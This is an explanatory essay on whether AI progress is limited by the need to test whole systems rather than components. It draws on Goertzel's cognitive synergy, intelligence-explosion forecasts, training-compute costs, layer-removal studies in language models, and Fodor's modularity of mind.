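# Is AI research slowed by the need to test whole systems rather than separate components?

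## What does the claim say, and what has to be true for it to matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers work largely by changing part of a system, testing the change, and keeping it if the results improve. One long-running argument holds that many parts of an AI system work only in combination, so researchers can judge a new idea only by building and running the whole system with the idea included. Whole systems are expensive, and the largest take months to train. If every idea needs such a test, AI can improve only as fast as the tests are completed, no matter how many ideas there are or whether AI systems do the research themselves.

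Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) gave an early, blunt version of the claim in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They imagined a system with ten essential parts that is badly impaired with only eight of them and nearly useless with only six. Their argument was about measuring progress, but it also applies to the speed of research, since a researcher who cannot measure an improvement cannot easily build on it.

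### How developers build a current AI system

A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer.

Developers begin with pre-training. They run huge amounts of text through the network and, after each batch, adjust its numbers so that it predicts the next word slightly better. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples that show the behaviour they want, such as answering a question rather than continuing it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and a program or another model scores its attempts. Further training then makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues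 (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, credit much recent progress in mathematics and coding to this method, because software can check answers quickly in those fields. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

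The trained model still only turns an input into an output. To turn it into an agent that can repair a program or run an experiment, developers wrap it in a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and instructions, and returns the results of its actions to it. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Each stage builds on the output of the one before it. The full effect of a change to the network's layers therefore appears only after pre-training, post-training and the harness have been applied, which is one reason such a change is awkward to test.

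### Three levels of test

In an invented example, a researcher designs a version of the attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the words before it, that needs less computation. She has three ways to find out whether it is any good.

She can start with a component test, which scores one part by its own inputs and outputs without running the rest of the system. She records the inputs to the attention layer of an existing model, feeds them to the new layer, and measures its speed, its memory use and how closely its output matches the old layer's. The test needs only one chip and gives a result the same day. But a close match is a doubtful sign of how well a model built with the new layer would work. A layer that matches poorly might still make a good model, because the neighbouring layers would adjust to it in a real training run, while even the small errors in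 a nearly perfect match might add up over a hundred layers and make the model fail.

A whole-system test avoids that problem because the researcher changes one part and measures how the complete system then performs. She can do this at small scale by training two complete but small models, identical except for the attention layer, with perhaps a thousandth of the compute (the amount of calculation) that goes into a leading model. She then compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. Because every other part is present, she has a fair chance of noticing if the new layer clashes with one of them. But she cannot see directly whether the advantage lasts as the model grows. Chan and colleagues cite research in which the transformer brought large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so a laboratory that had tried it only at small scale could have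 undervalued it.

The remaining test is the frontier-scale run, which puts the new layer in a model at or near the size of the largest current ones. This is the test that matters commercially, but it is a poor experiment because a strict comparison needs two runs, one with the new layer and one without. Few developers would want to pay for a second flagship model just to learn what one layer contributed.

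### What a full-size test costs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, has estimated the final training run of GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Its ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 for each hour of each chip. The midpoints for chips and days, at the typical market price of $2, give:

70,000 chips × 127.5 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $430 million

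All the low figures together would make it about $130 million, and all the high ones about $1.2 billion. A run with a thousandth of the compute would cost some $430,000 on the middle estimate, so the compute of one frontier-scale run pays for 1,000 small ones. The small run is also quick: on 1,000 chips it would take about nine days. (A thousandth of the compute does not mean a thousandth of the network. Training compute grows roughly with the size of the network multiplied by the amount of text, so the small run might use a network 32 times smaller and 32 times less text.)

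Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, based on press reports and a guess about how the company spread its research costs over several years. That sum would have bought about a dozen runs like GPT-4.5's, so a company that trusted only full-size tests could have tried about a dozen ideas that year. The same money would have bought nearly 12,000 runs at a thousandth of the compute.

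Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their accounts when they went public. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. It is hard to believe that three companies would spend this way if smaller tests taught them nothing. Still, the figures do not show how large the experiments were, and some may have been close to full size. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

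The size of the final run also doesn't track the cost of finding out what to put in it. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, about triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The dollar figures for GPT-4.5 are therefore already dated, but the ratio of one to a thousand doesn't depend on the price of compute.

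### Four premises

For the need to test whole systems to hold back AI research, four things have to be true at once:

1. The parts of an AI system interact strongly.
2. No cheaper test predicts the result of a full-size one.
3. Whole-system tests are expensive or slow.
4. Testing, rather than ideas or programming, is what limits progress.

Changes to an AI system interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present. Suppose a new attention layer alone cuts a model's errors by 2% and a new training recipe alone cuts them by 3%. If the two together cut errors by about 5%, two teams can work separately and add up their results. If together they cut errors by 10%, or make the model worse, the teams need to test them in combination. Thórisson, an AI researcher, regards the human mind as a densely coupled system in which any subdivision leaves out important connections. Tomasik,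 in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, doubts that general intelligence has a set of components that must all be in place before the whole works. He expects partial versions of the components to yield partial general intelligence, with human help and narrower software filling the gaps.

Even very strong interaction between parts would not settle whether the need to test whole systems slows AI research. Interaction undermines component tests, but a small-scale run contains all the parts and their interactions, so it misleads only where the effect of a change depends on size. Showing that small runs mislead therefore takes different evidence from showing that parts interact. Chan and colleagues leave open whether small runs predict large ones. Low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate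 some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) present an economic model whose conclusion reverses depending on whether progress needs frontier-scale experiments or can rely on smaller ones.

The third premise covers tests that are expensive or slow, which are separate problems. A richer laboratory can run more tests at once, but it can't as easily make a single test finish sooner, and the longest training runs now take three months or more. Some whole-system tests involve no training, however. A developer can put a new harness around an existing model and run the benchmark again. Post-training is an intermediate case, in which developers improve the same model repeatedly without redoing the pre-training, although Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far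 this can go. The premise may well hold for a new kind of layer but fail for a new way of giving a model its tools.

Lastly, testing has to be what limits the pace of research. Tests could be necessary, expensive and slow without being the limit. If good ideas are rare, or if a team needs six months to program one, chips will sit idle until researchers have something to test. This balance is shifting. Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own figures, that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As programming takes less time, researchers are more likely to end up waiting for tests, so this premise could be false one year and true a few years later.

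### Why forecasters care

The claim matters because of an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers treats this step from each generation of machines to the next as the basic argument for an explosion.

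Good's argument is about design. It leaves out how the machine would find out whether a design works, which is the step that the claim about whole-system tests concerns.

Forecasters distinguish several ways AI might speed up its own development. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of progress, any of which could contribute to an explosion. Chan and colleagues focus on software, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They define an explosion as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. They also estimate that, once AI systems match human experts at research and cost no more to run than today's, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent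 of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

In a software intelligence explosion, however, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed, and the researchers need those chips both for tests and for their own thinking. If a million AI researchers had a budget like OpenAI's in 2024 and could learn only from frontier-scale runs, they would have about a dozen results a year to share. They would have thousands if they could learn from runs a thousand times cheaper. Chan and colleagues' list of frictions that might slow an explosion includes compute for experiments, for which they find mixed evidence, and processes that simply take time, such as long training runs, for which they find no direct evidence.

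The worry is older than today's models. On 19 January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg wrote to the Extropy email list after a workshop at which, he said, some people had seemed remarkably confident about how fast machines would improve themselves. He asked which factor would limit the speed most, and how anyone could find out. His candidates were:

- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
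- the gathering of empirical information, by experiment or by interacting with an environment
- software complexity
- the demand for hardware compared with the supply
- bandwidth
- delays due to the speed of light

The need for whole-system tests combines three of these. Interactions arise in complex software, researchers discover them through experiments, and those experiments use up hardware.

Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, went through Sandberg's list and judged none of the items likely to prevent an explosion. On experiments, they argued that research was short of scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it had also reached the limit of how fast anyone can experiment. They expected more scientists, human or machine, to find quicker methods. This argument still has force, because a cleverer researcher may learn from a small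 run what a less able one needs a large run to learn. But it rested on their observation that companies complained about scarce and costly staff and never about the slowness of nature, which is harder to say of an industry that spends billions of dollars a year on research compute.

On software complexity, they answered that an AI could leave its software unchanged and move to faster hardware. That answer doesn't help when the hardware stays the same, which is the case that now concerns forecasters most.

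On bandwidth, Loosemore and Goertzel replied that AI researchers would seldom have to wait for one another, because so many research problems split into parts that they can tackle separately. Three months later, Goertzel and Wigmore argued that the parts of a general intelligence do little without one another. The two positions are compatible, because researchers can improve different parts without communicating and still have to wait their turn on the same machine to learn whether any of the parts work.

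## Why might the parts of a general intelligence only work together?

When Goertzel and Wigmore wrote their 2011 article, they were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Their design, OpenCog, combined several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process. They wanted to show sceptics and funders that they were making progress, but nobody had a convincing way to measure it. Researchers broadly agreed on what a finished AGI should be able to do, such as earn a university degree on the same terms as a human student, but they had no agreed test for a half-finished one. Proposed tests included answering questions about a story and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Some researchers thought only a system far along the path to AGI could pass them, while others expected a special-purpose program to pass.

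### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore traced the difficulty to what they called cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components helping one another. They illustrated it with an imagined system that has ten essential parts and is nearly useless with only six. They didn't think anyone could list the ten. Another design might need seven parts and work badly with five, or it might have no separate parts, only adjustable quantities that all have to be about right.

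Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, gave a more exact account of the help. A mental process is stuck when it sees no available step that is likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck, so that the other can take over. In Goertzel's example, a system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to work out whether Bob is helpful. Logical inference might get there only at great cost. It may be cheaper to translate the problem into the form that a different process uses, let that process solve it, and translate the answer back:

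cost of translating + cost of solving the other way + cost of translating back ≪ cost of solving by inference alone

Goertzel offered this inequality as a conjecture about how synergy tends to work, and did not prove it.

This is a milder kind of dependence than the ten-part example. Suppose two processes each get stuck 30% of the time, independently, and either can take over from the other. A system with both is stuck 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and adding a third such process lowers this to 2.7%. Losing one process makes the system worse, but it still works most of the time. A machine would be nearly useless until the last parts were added only if most tasks needed nearly all the parts at once, which is a much stronger assumption.

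### Why a simpler program might win every test

Even strong synergy would leave partial progress measurable. Suppose a system scores 2 out of 100 on some test with six of its parts, 20 with eight and 100 with all ten. The scores badly understate how much of the work is done, but they still rank the three versions correctly. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore added a stronger hypothesis, tricky cognitive synergy. It holds that for any given task, somebody can build a program much simpler than the six-part system that does the task much better. If such a program scores 50, it beats both unfinished systems, even though they are a few parts short of an AGI and it is not a step towards one.

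The article gives two possible reasons. Components that must cooperate may be harder to create than components that work alone, and they may also need to be more complicated, since each must handle what all the others send it. In OpenCog, fitting a process into the whole system tended to take more work than getting a similar one to run by itself. That is one team's experience with one design, and the article offers no other evidence.

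Plain synergy is enough to support their advice that developers shouldn't read much into a lack of impressive early results. The claim that no performance test can reveal partial progress needs the tricky version. Plain synergy is also enough to slow research. A researcher who adds an excellent memory component to a system missing half its parts will see little improvement, so she can't tell the excellent component from a poor one.

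But that is mostly a problem of getting started. Once all ten parts are in place, strong synergy makes each of them easier to test. The researcher still has to run the complete system, but each run is informative because replacing any one part with a better or worse version has a large effect on the whole.

### Small improvements that need large changes

Loosemore replied under the article that he expected the same sensitivity inside each component as well as between components. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules had this internal sensitivity.

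Loosemore pictured two spaces, one of possible sets of mechanisms and one of possible behaviours. A developer whose system works poorly wants a slightly better behaviour, which is close to the current one in the space of behaviours. She could reach it through small adjustments to the system if similar behaviours came from similar designs. But Loosemore thought the design she needed would often be very far from her current one, in which case small adjustments would fail and nobody on the team would know why.

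Unlike missing parts, a trap of this kind could slow improvement even after researchers had a complete system. Loosemore proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had already found a region of designs where small changes have small effects. Goertzel was more hopeful, and thought researchers could find workable designs through careful analysis and then tune them by experiment.

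Neither of them had data on how common the traps are. The later success of neural networks is some evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. Developers train a network by repeatedly making small changes to billions of numbers, which works only because such changes usually have small, predictable effects on the output. But training leaves the network's design fixed, and a change to the design, such as a new kind of layer, could still have unforeseen effects.

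### Making subsystems cooperate

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, argues that interdependence between the parts of an AI would slow progress. It disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours. The essay's "subsystems argument" is that any superintelligent system will need many subsystems specialised for different tasks. Developers will have to stop any one subsystem from dominating the others or slowing down the whole, and keep information and decisions from piling up between them. They can do that only through a great deal of trial and error, which takes time.

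This argument is a persuasive reply to a forecast of hours, but it doesn't establish how long the trial and error would take. It might take human engineers decades, or a large number of AI researchers with cheap tests a few months. The argument also fits some systems better than others. In a neural network, training does much of the work of fitting the parts together, since the layers start with random numbers and training adjusts them all at once. But developers still have to figure out by hand how a model, its tools and its memory should work together in a harness.

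Bostrom had used interdependence to argue that progress could be sudden. If one subsystem improves quickly but contributes nothing until it passes a threshold, the whole system may start improving very fast once it does. The essay objects that he assumed the subsystem's quick improvement without establishing it. That is a fair objection to the timescale, but a sudden gain doesn't require a subsystem that improves quickly. If a system is impaired only because it lacks one part, performance will jump when that part is added, even if developers spent twenty years on it.

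In the discussion under the 2011 article, Goertzel proposed testing AGI programs on a wide variety of tasks not announced in advance. He predicted that most programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve suddenly, and then improve steadily.

### Earlier calls to study complete systems

Allen Newell, who worked in both psychology and AI, worried that research on separate parts of the mind would never add up to an understanding of the whole. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) listed 59 phenomena psychologists had found in the laboratory and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether a mental process is serial or parallel. Newell admired the individual experiments, but the questions never seemed to get resolved. For example, hundreds of papers had tried to explain how people recall two series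 of items played to different ears at once, and new explanations were still appearing.

Newell blamed this partly on people's freedom in how they do a task. Two people, or one person on two occasions, may use quite different methods, and an experiment on short-term memory alone doesn't determine which method they use. Psychologists lacked a model of what he called "the glue", the control structure that determines which operation the mind carries out next. He suggested building models complete enough to perform the experimental task, directing many studies at one complex task such as chess, or writing a single program that could do many different tasks.

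He did not object to small experiments in themselves. One of his examples was Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people work out 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau built a model of the whole calculation, then ran a separate small study for each number the model needed, such as the time it takes to move a digit in or out of memory. The results could be combined because Dansereau already had a complete model to fit them into.

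Newell also exempted AI from his complaint. He observed that new programs did everything their predecessors did and more. AI researchers were already building the working systems he wanted psychologists to build.

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the usual division of a mind into units that process information and pass it to one another. He built complete robots in stages, from parts that each linked perception directly to action and interacted little with the others. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, describes the parts as independent layers of reactive behaviour and the approach as inspired by evolution.

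Brooks and Goertzel both wanted to work on complete systems. Goertzel expected a half-built mind to do almost nothing because its parts depend on one another. Brooks, by contrast, designed his robots' parts to be nearly independent, which let him add abilities to a machine that already worked.

Robots are slow and expensive to experiment on, but researchers can study complete agents without them. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes using software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments need relatively little money, effort or expertise. A test therefore isn't expensive just because it requires a complete system. An agent that manages files, for example, can attempt the same job hundreds of times in a day.

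### Whether evolution could have built such a mind

Tomasik argues from evolution that general intelligence does not depend on a crucial set of components that only work together. Natural selection is unlikely to produce anything that works only when every part is present, because the unfinished versions give an animal no advantage. Human intelligence therefore probably developed through a long series of minds that each worked, and Tomasik expects AI to develop the same way.

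Tomasik applies this to reading. Bostrom had suggested that an AI might improve suddenly once it could read well enough to absorb the contents of the internet. Tomasik replies that developers would have a system that reads like a six-year-old before they had one that reads like a ten-year-old, and they would already have put the earlier system to work on the internet. Companies turn even modest gains into products, so they don't wait for the last component. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

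The evolutionary argument shows that at least one gradual route to intelligence exists, but not that the parts of the finished mind can work separately. A flatworm lives without a heart or lungs, but a human dies without either, because the rest of the body came to depend on them after they appeared. Parts of the brain may have become indispensable in the same way. Engineers also don't have to follow a gradual route. A team that plans ten cooperating components from the start can easily build six of them and still not have a working system.

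Tomasik does accept a weaker kind of dependence. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. These bottlenecks would slow progress, but they wouldn't make an incomplete system useless. Researchers have since tried to measure this slowing effect with mathematical models of interdependence.

### Before and after the first complete system

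Besides pointing to the shortage of scientists, Loosemore and Goertzel suggested that the time an experiment takes may depend on who designs it. They granted that some experiments resist speeding up, just as nine women can't produce a baby in a month. But a human team might wait for a silicon crystal to grow when a cleverer researcher could get the same information from a few quick micro-experiments.

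In 2011, Goertzel co-wrote an article with Loosemore that splits research into separate parts, and another with Wigmore that calls the parts of a mind nearly useless alone. The articles also concern different periods. Loosemore and Goertzel date the intelligence explosion from the moment when a sufficiently skilled AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", and explicitly set aside how hard it is to build that first AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore were writing about the period before it exists, when parts are still missing. Once researchers have a complete system, they can each take a copy, change a different part and see what happens.

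This makes the two articles consistent, but it also means that every test uses a complete AGI. The number of tests depends on how many copies the available hardware can run and how much retraining each change needs. Loosemore and Goertzel partly acknowledged this problem. They wrote that if the first AGI needed a supercomputer, it would be hard to copy, and the intelligence explosion would start slowly until cheaper hardware let it speed up. They also allowed that connections inside a single AGI might limit its improvement. If its working memory needed everything connected to everything else, the resources needed to enlarge that memory would rise explosively.

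Loosemore's own views are harder to reconcile. The traps he described remain after a system is complete, and an AGI trying to improve itself could fall into them too. The joint article suggests faster hardware as a way around difficult software, but that doesn't help while the stock of chips stays fixed. He could answer that an AGI modelled on the human mind would be among the designs where small changes have small effects. But developers of language models have not followed his advice to stay close to the human design.

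### Language models with missing parts

In 2011 Goertzel had no partly general system to test his prediction on. Language models now offer one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided general intelligence into ten abilities, which they took from the leading theory behind human intelligence tests, and gave each a tenth of the total score. A full 100% means matching a well-educated adult. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

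| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored above zero on six of the ten abilities, the number at which Goertzel and Wigmore's imagined system can hardly do anything. Yet people paid for GPT-4 to help with writing and programming. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, though it still scored zero for storing new memories. Two models can't show whether there was a jump between them, but they show that a system can be useful, and become much more useful, with an entire ability missing.

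The comparison is imperfect because Hendrycks and colleagues measured abilities, while Goertzel and Wigmore wrote about mechanisms. GPT-4's zero for vision doesn't mean it lacked one of ten internal components. Goertzel had also warned that tests designed for people may mislead when applied to machines. People who solve verbal analogies well tend to be good at many other things, whereas the analogy-solving programs of 2011 could do nothing else useful.

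He raised another objection when a participant on an AGI email list suggested combining many tests into one. The ranking of systems, he replied, would depend on how the tests were weighted. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much difference this makes. He took the same ten scores and combined them with a generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores, and p sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5 (Fourati's figure is a point above the original). As p falls, low scores count for more. With p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is 0% for both models. Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

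The harmonic mean overstates how strictly the ten abilities depend on one another. By that measure GPT-4 and GPT-5 are equally useless, which anyone who has used both knows is wrong, and Fourati himself calls that end of the scale too punitive. He supports his preferred measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. The match may be a coincidence. For it to hold, a later model that scored 95% on the test would need almost full marks on all ten abilities.

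*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties, which avoids having to choose weights for them. The resulting profile of strengths and weaknesses shows a missing ability without discounting the others.

A defender of synergy could say that language models are only very good special-purpose programs, and that the jump will come when someone supplies the missing parts. This is difficult to disprove, but the hypothesis would then lose most of its importance for the speed of research, because language models already write much of the code at AI companies. A better defence is that developers built language models by training complete networks and then larger ones, rather than by adding one cognitive component after another. Many abilities improved together. The parts inside could depend heavily on one another without ever leaving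 developers with a useless half-built system.

Researchers can test whether the parts of a trained network depend on each other by removing layers. They usually measure the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing one of three chosen layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% or 6.5%, depending on the layer. If these effects added up, removing all three layers would raise it by 17%. The actual rise was 22.3%, so the layers interact, but only mildly.

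The damage from removing layers from a language model depends heavily on which layers are removed. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested in Meta's Llama-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layers from the end of two other models did far more damage, raising perplexity to 62 in one and 2,467 in the other. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar contrast in eight smaller models, which still worked well without a middle layer but failed without the first. These results are only an indirect test of synergy, because a layer is not a cognitive component like a memory system, but they suggest that a network can have a few indispensable parts and many that it can nearly do without.

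Whether the damage looks gradual or sudden also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that Llama-2-70B, a larger model, could lose up to about half its layers before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed, but its ability to predict the next word got steadily worse as it lost more layers. To a researcher who looked only at the question-answering scores, the model would seem to work until it had lost too many parts and then fail, much as Goertzel and Wigmore imagined.

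## Is the human mind made of parts that work on their own?

Unlike Goertzel, who described a mind of ten cooperating components, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in his well-known book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that some parts of the mind work almost alone, and that these are the only parts scientists are likely to understand. If the same holds for machines, researchers could build and test some of an AI's abilities separately but would have to test its reasoning in a complete system.

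### Fodor's modules

Fodor called the self-contained parts modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features he thought typical of them. A module handles one kind of information, starts automatically and finishes within about half a second. The rest of the mind gets only its output, which is fairly simple. For example, a person sees a dog but is not aware of the steps that turn light on the retina into the sight of a dog. A module also tends to occupy its own area of the brain, break down in its own way and develop on its own schedule in childhood.

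The ninth feature, which Fodor cared about most, is informational encapsulation. While a module works, it can use only its input and the information it stores itself. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Fodor's candidates for modules included colour perception, sentence parsing, and face and voice recognition.

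Encapsulation would also make a component test trustworthy. If a part uses only its input and its own stored information, an experimenter who supplies the right input will get the same output whether or not the rest of the system is running.

Fodor thought that central reasoning, which decides what to believe and what to do, could not be encapsulated, or sealed off from the rest of what a person knows. Anything a person knows might bear on a question, so even a fact about botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. The support for a belief also depends on how simply it fits with everything else the person believes. This made Fodor pessimistic about psychology, because science needs subsystems that "behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ", and he thought central reasoning, unlike modules, did not meet this condition.

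Fodor's argument raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain reasoning. An engineer has an easier task, because she can change a complete system and see whether it reasons better without understanding why. The argument only gives her a reason to expect that she will need to test whole systems.

Even perception may be less independent of other mental processes than Fodor believed. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". A single speech module that takes in both sound and sight could explain this. That explanation is harder to extend to another illusion, in which people who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes, because no plausible specialised system handles both flashes and beeps. Sentence context also affects which word people hear when a cough replaces the sound before "eel". They hear "wheel" in a sentence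 about an axle and "peel" in one about an orange. A test that played isolated words to the hearing component would miss this effect.

### Minds made of nothing but modules

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to the whole mind, a view known as massive modularity. They argued in 1992 that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and mates, and that natural selection would have favoured a specialised mechanism for each because specialised mechanisms are faster and more reliable than general ones.

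In 2006, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that evolution can build complex systems in small steps only if it can change one part without disrupting the others. Since the mind is complex and evolved, he concluded, it probably consists of parts that can change separately. If he is right, minds should be well suited to component tests.

Some traits can't change separately. An animal can't easily evolve a different number of lungs, because the mechanisms that produce two lungs depend on those that make the body symmetrical. The growth of different brain areas also appears to be linked. Critics of Cosmides and Tooby point out that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised problem-solvers.

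Massive modularity also uses a much weaker idea of a module. Carruthers gives up Fodor's encapsulation and requires only that a module can't use *all* the information elsewhere in the mind. In another paper, Carruthers describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". A module that can use information from some other modules can behave quite differently without them. Massive modularity therefore gives less support to component tests than Fodor's theory does, even though it proposes more modules.

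Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a vast number of simple agents, none of them intelligent. To build a tower of blocks, a child uses an agent for adding a block, which relies on others to find, grasp and move it. None of these agents contains a concept of a tower. Testing a grasping agent alone would be easy, but it would reveal almost nothing about intelligence, which in Minsky's theory comes from how the agents are organised.

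### Faces and voices in the brain

The best-studied candidate for a module is face recognition. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned the brains of 15 people as they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces. The researchers marked this area in each person and then ran new comparisons on it. In five people it responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In another five it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, even when people had to match successive pictures. Because the researchers had chosen the area in advance, these results were less likely to be due to chance. The comparisons also let them reject the explanations that the area responds to anything human or to whatever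 people attend to.

A scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the brain needs it for the task. Injuries provide better evidence of whether it does. *The Fusiform Face Area* (Kanwisher and Yovel, 2006) reviews cases of prosopagnosia, in which brain damage destroys the ability to recognise faces. Most patients have other problems too, because injuries are usually large, but a few recognise objects with no detectable difficulty. They still know who people are and can identify them by voice. A patient known as CK had the opposite problem. He recognised faces normally but was very bad at recognising objects, and could no longer tell apart the toy soldiers he had collected.

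Recordings from monkeys show how specialised the tissue can be. Researchers placed electrodes in patches of cortex that scans had shown to respond to faces. Of the cells there that responded to pictures, 97% responded selectively to faces.

Voice recognition shows a similar pattern. In 2000 Pascal Belin and colleagues reported regions in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, that respond more to human voices than to other sounds, even when the voices are not speaking words. In 2009 Lúcia Garrido and colleagues described KH, a 60-year-old professional woman with normal hearing who had never been able to recognise people by their voices. She did badly on tests of famous and newly learned voices, but well on nearly all the tests of faces, speech, music and everyday sounds.

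### What a double dissociation shows

Brain damage can leave a patient unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. The patient CK had the opposite problem. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. It shows that face recognition depends on something object recognition can do without, and vice versa. The first case alone wouldn't show this, because recognising a face might simply be the hardest thing the visual system does, so that any damage would affect it first. CK's case rules this out, because if faces were merely harder, nobody could lose the ability to recognise objects and still recognise faces.

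Two visual abilities that can be impaired separately may still share some parts. Both need working eyes and the early stages of vision, and a patient who loses those fails at both. Separate impairments also don't show that each system has a single clearly defined job. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged an artificial network that had learned to link written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly affected concrete ones, although neither set specialised in either kind of word.

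The most important limit of this evidence for the question of testing is that these patients are whole people. AI researchers would call their injuries ablations, in which a working system loses one part and the experimenter measures what the rest can do. An ablation is therefore a whole-system test. CK's case shows that the rest of the mind could manage without normal object recognition. A component test would require taking the object-recognition system out of a brain and showing that it works by itself, which nobody has done.

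### Areas that change their job

Other evidence suggests that experience produces much of this specialisation. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks fairly similar throughout, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it carries out the same basic operation on different inputs. Experiments that rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for sound support this idea. Cells in the hearing cortex came to respond to the angle of lines, and the animals treated light that arrived by this route as something they saw.

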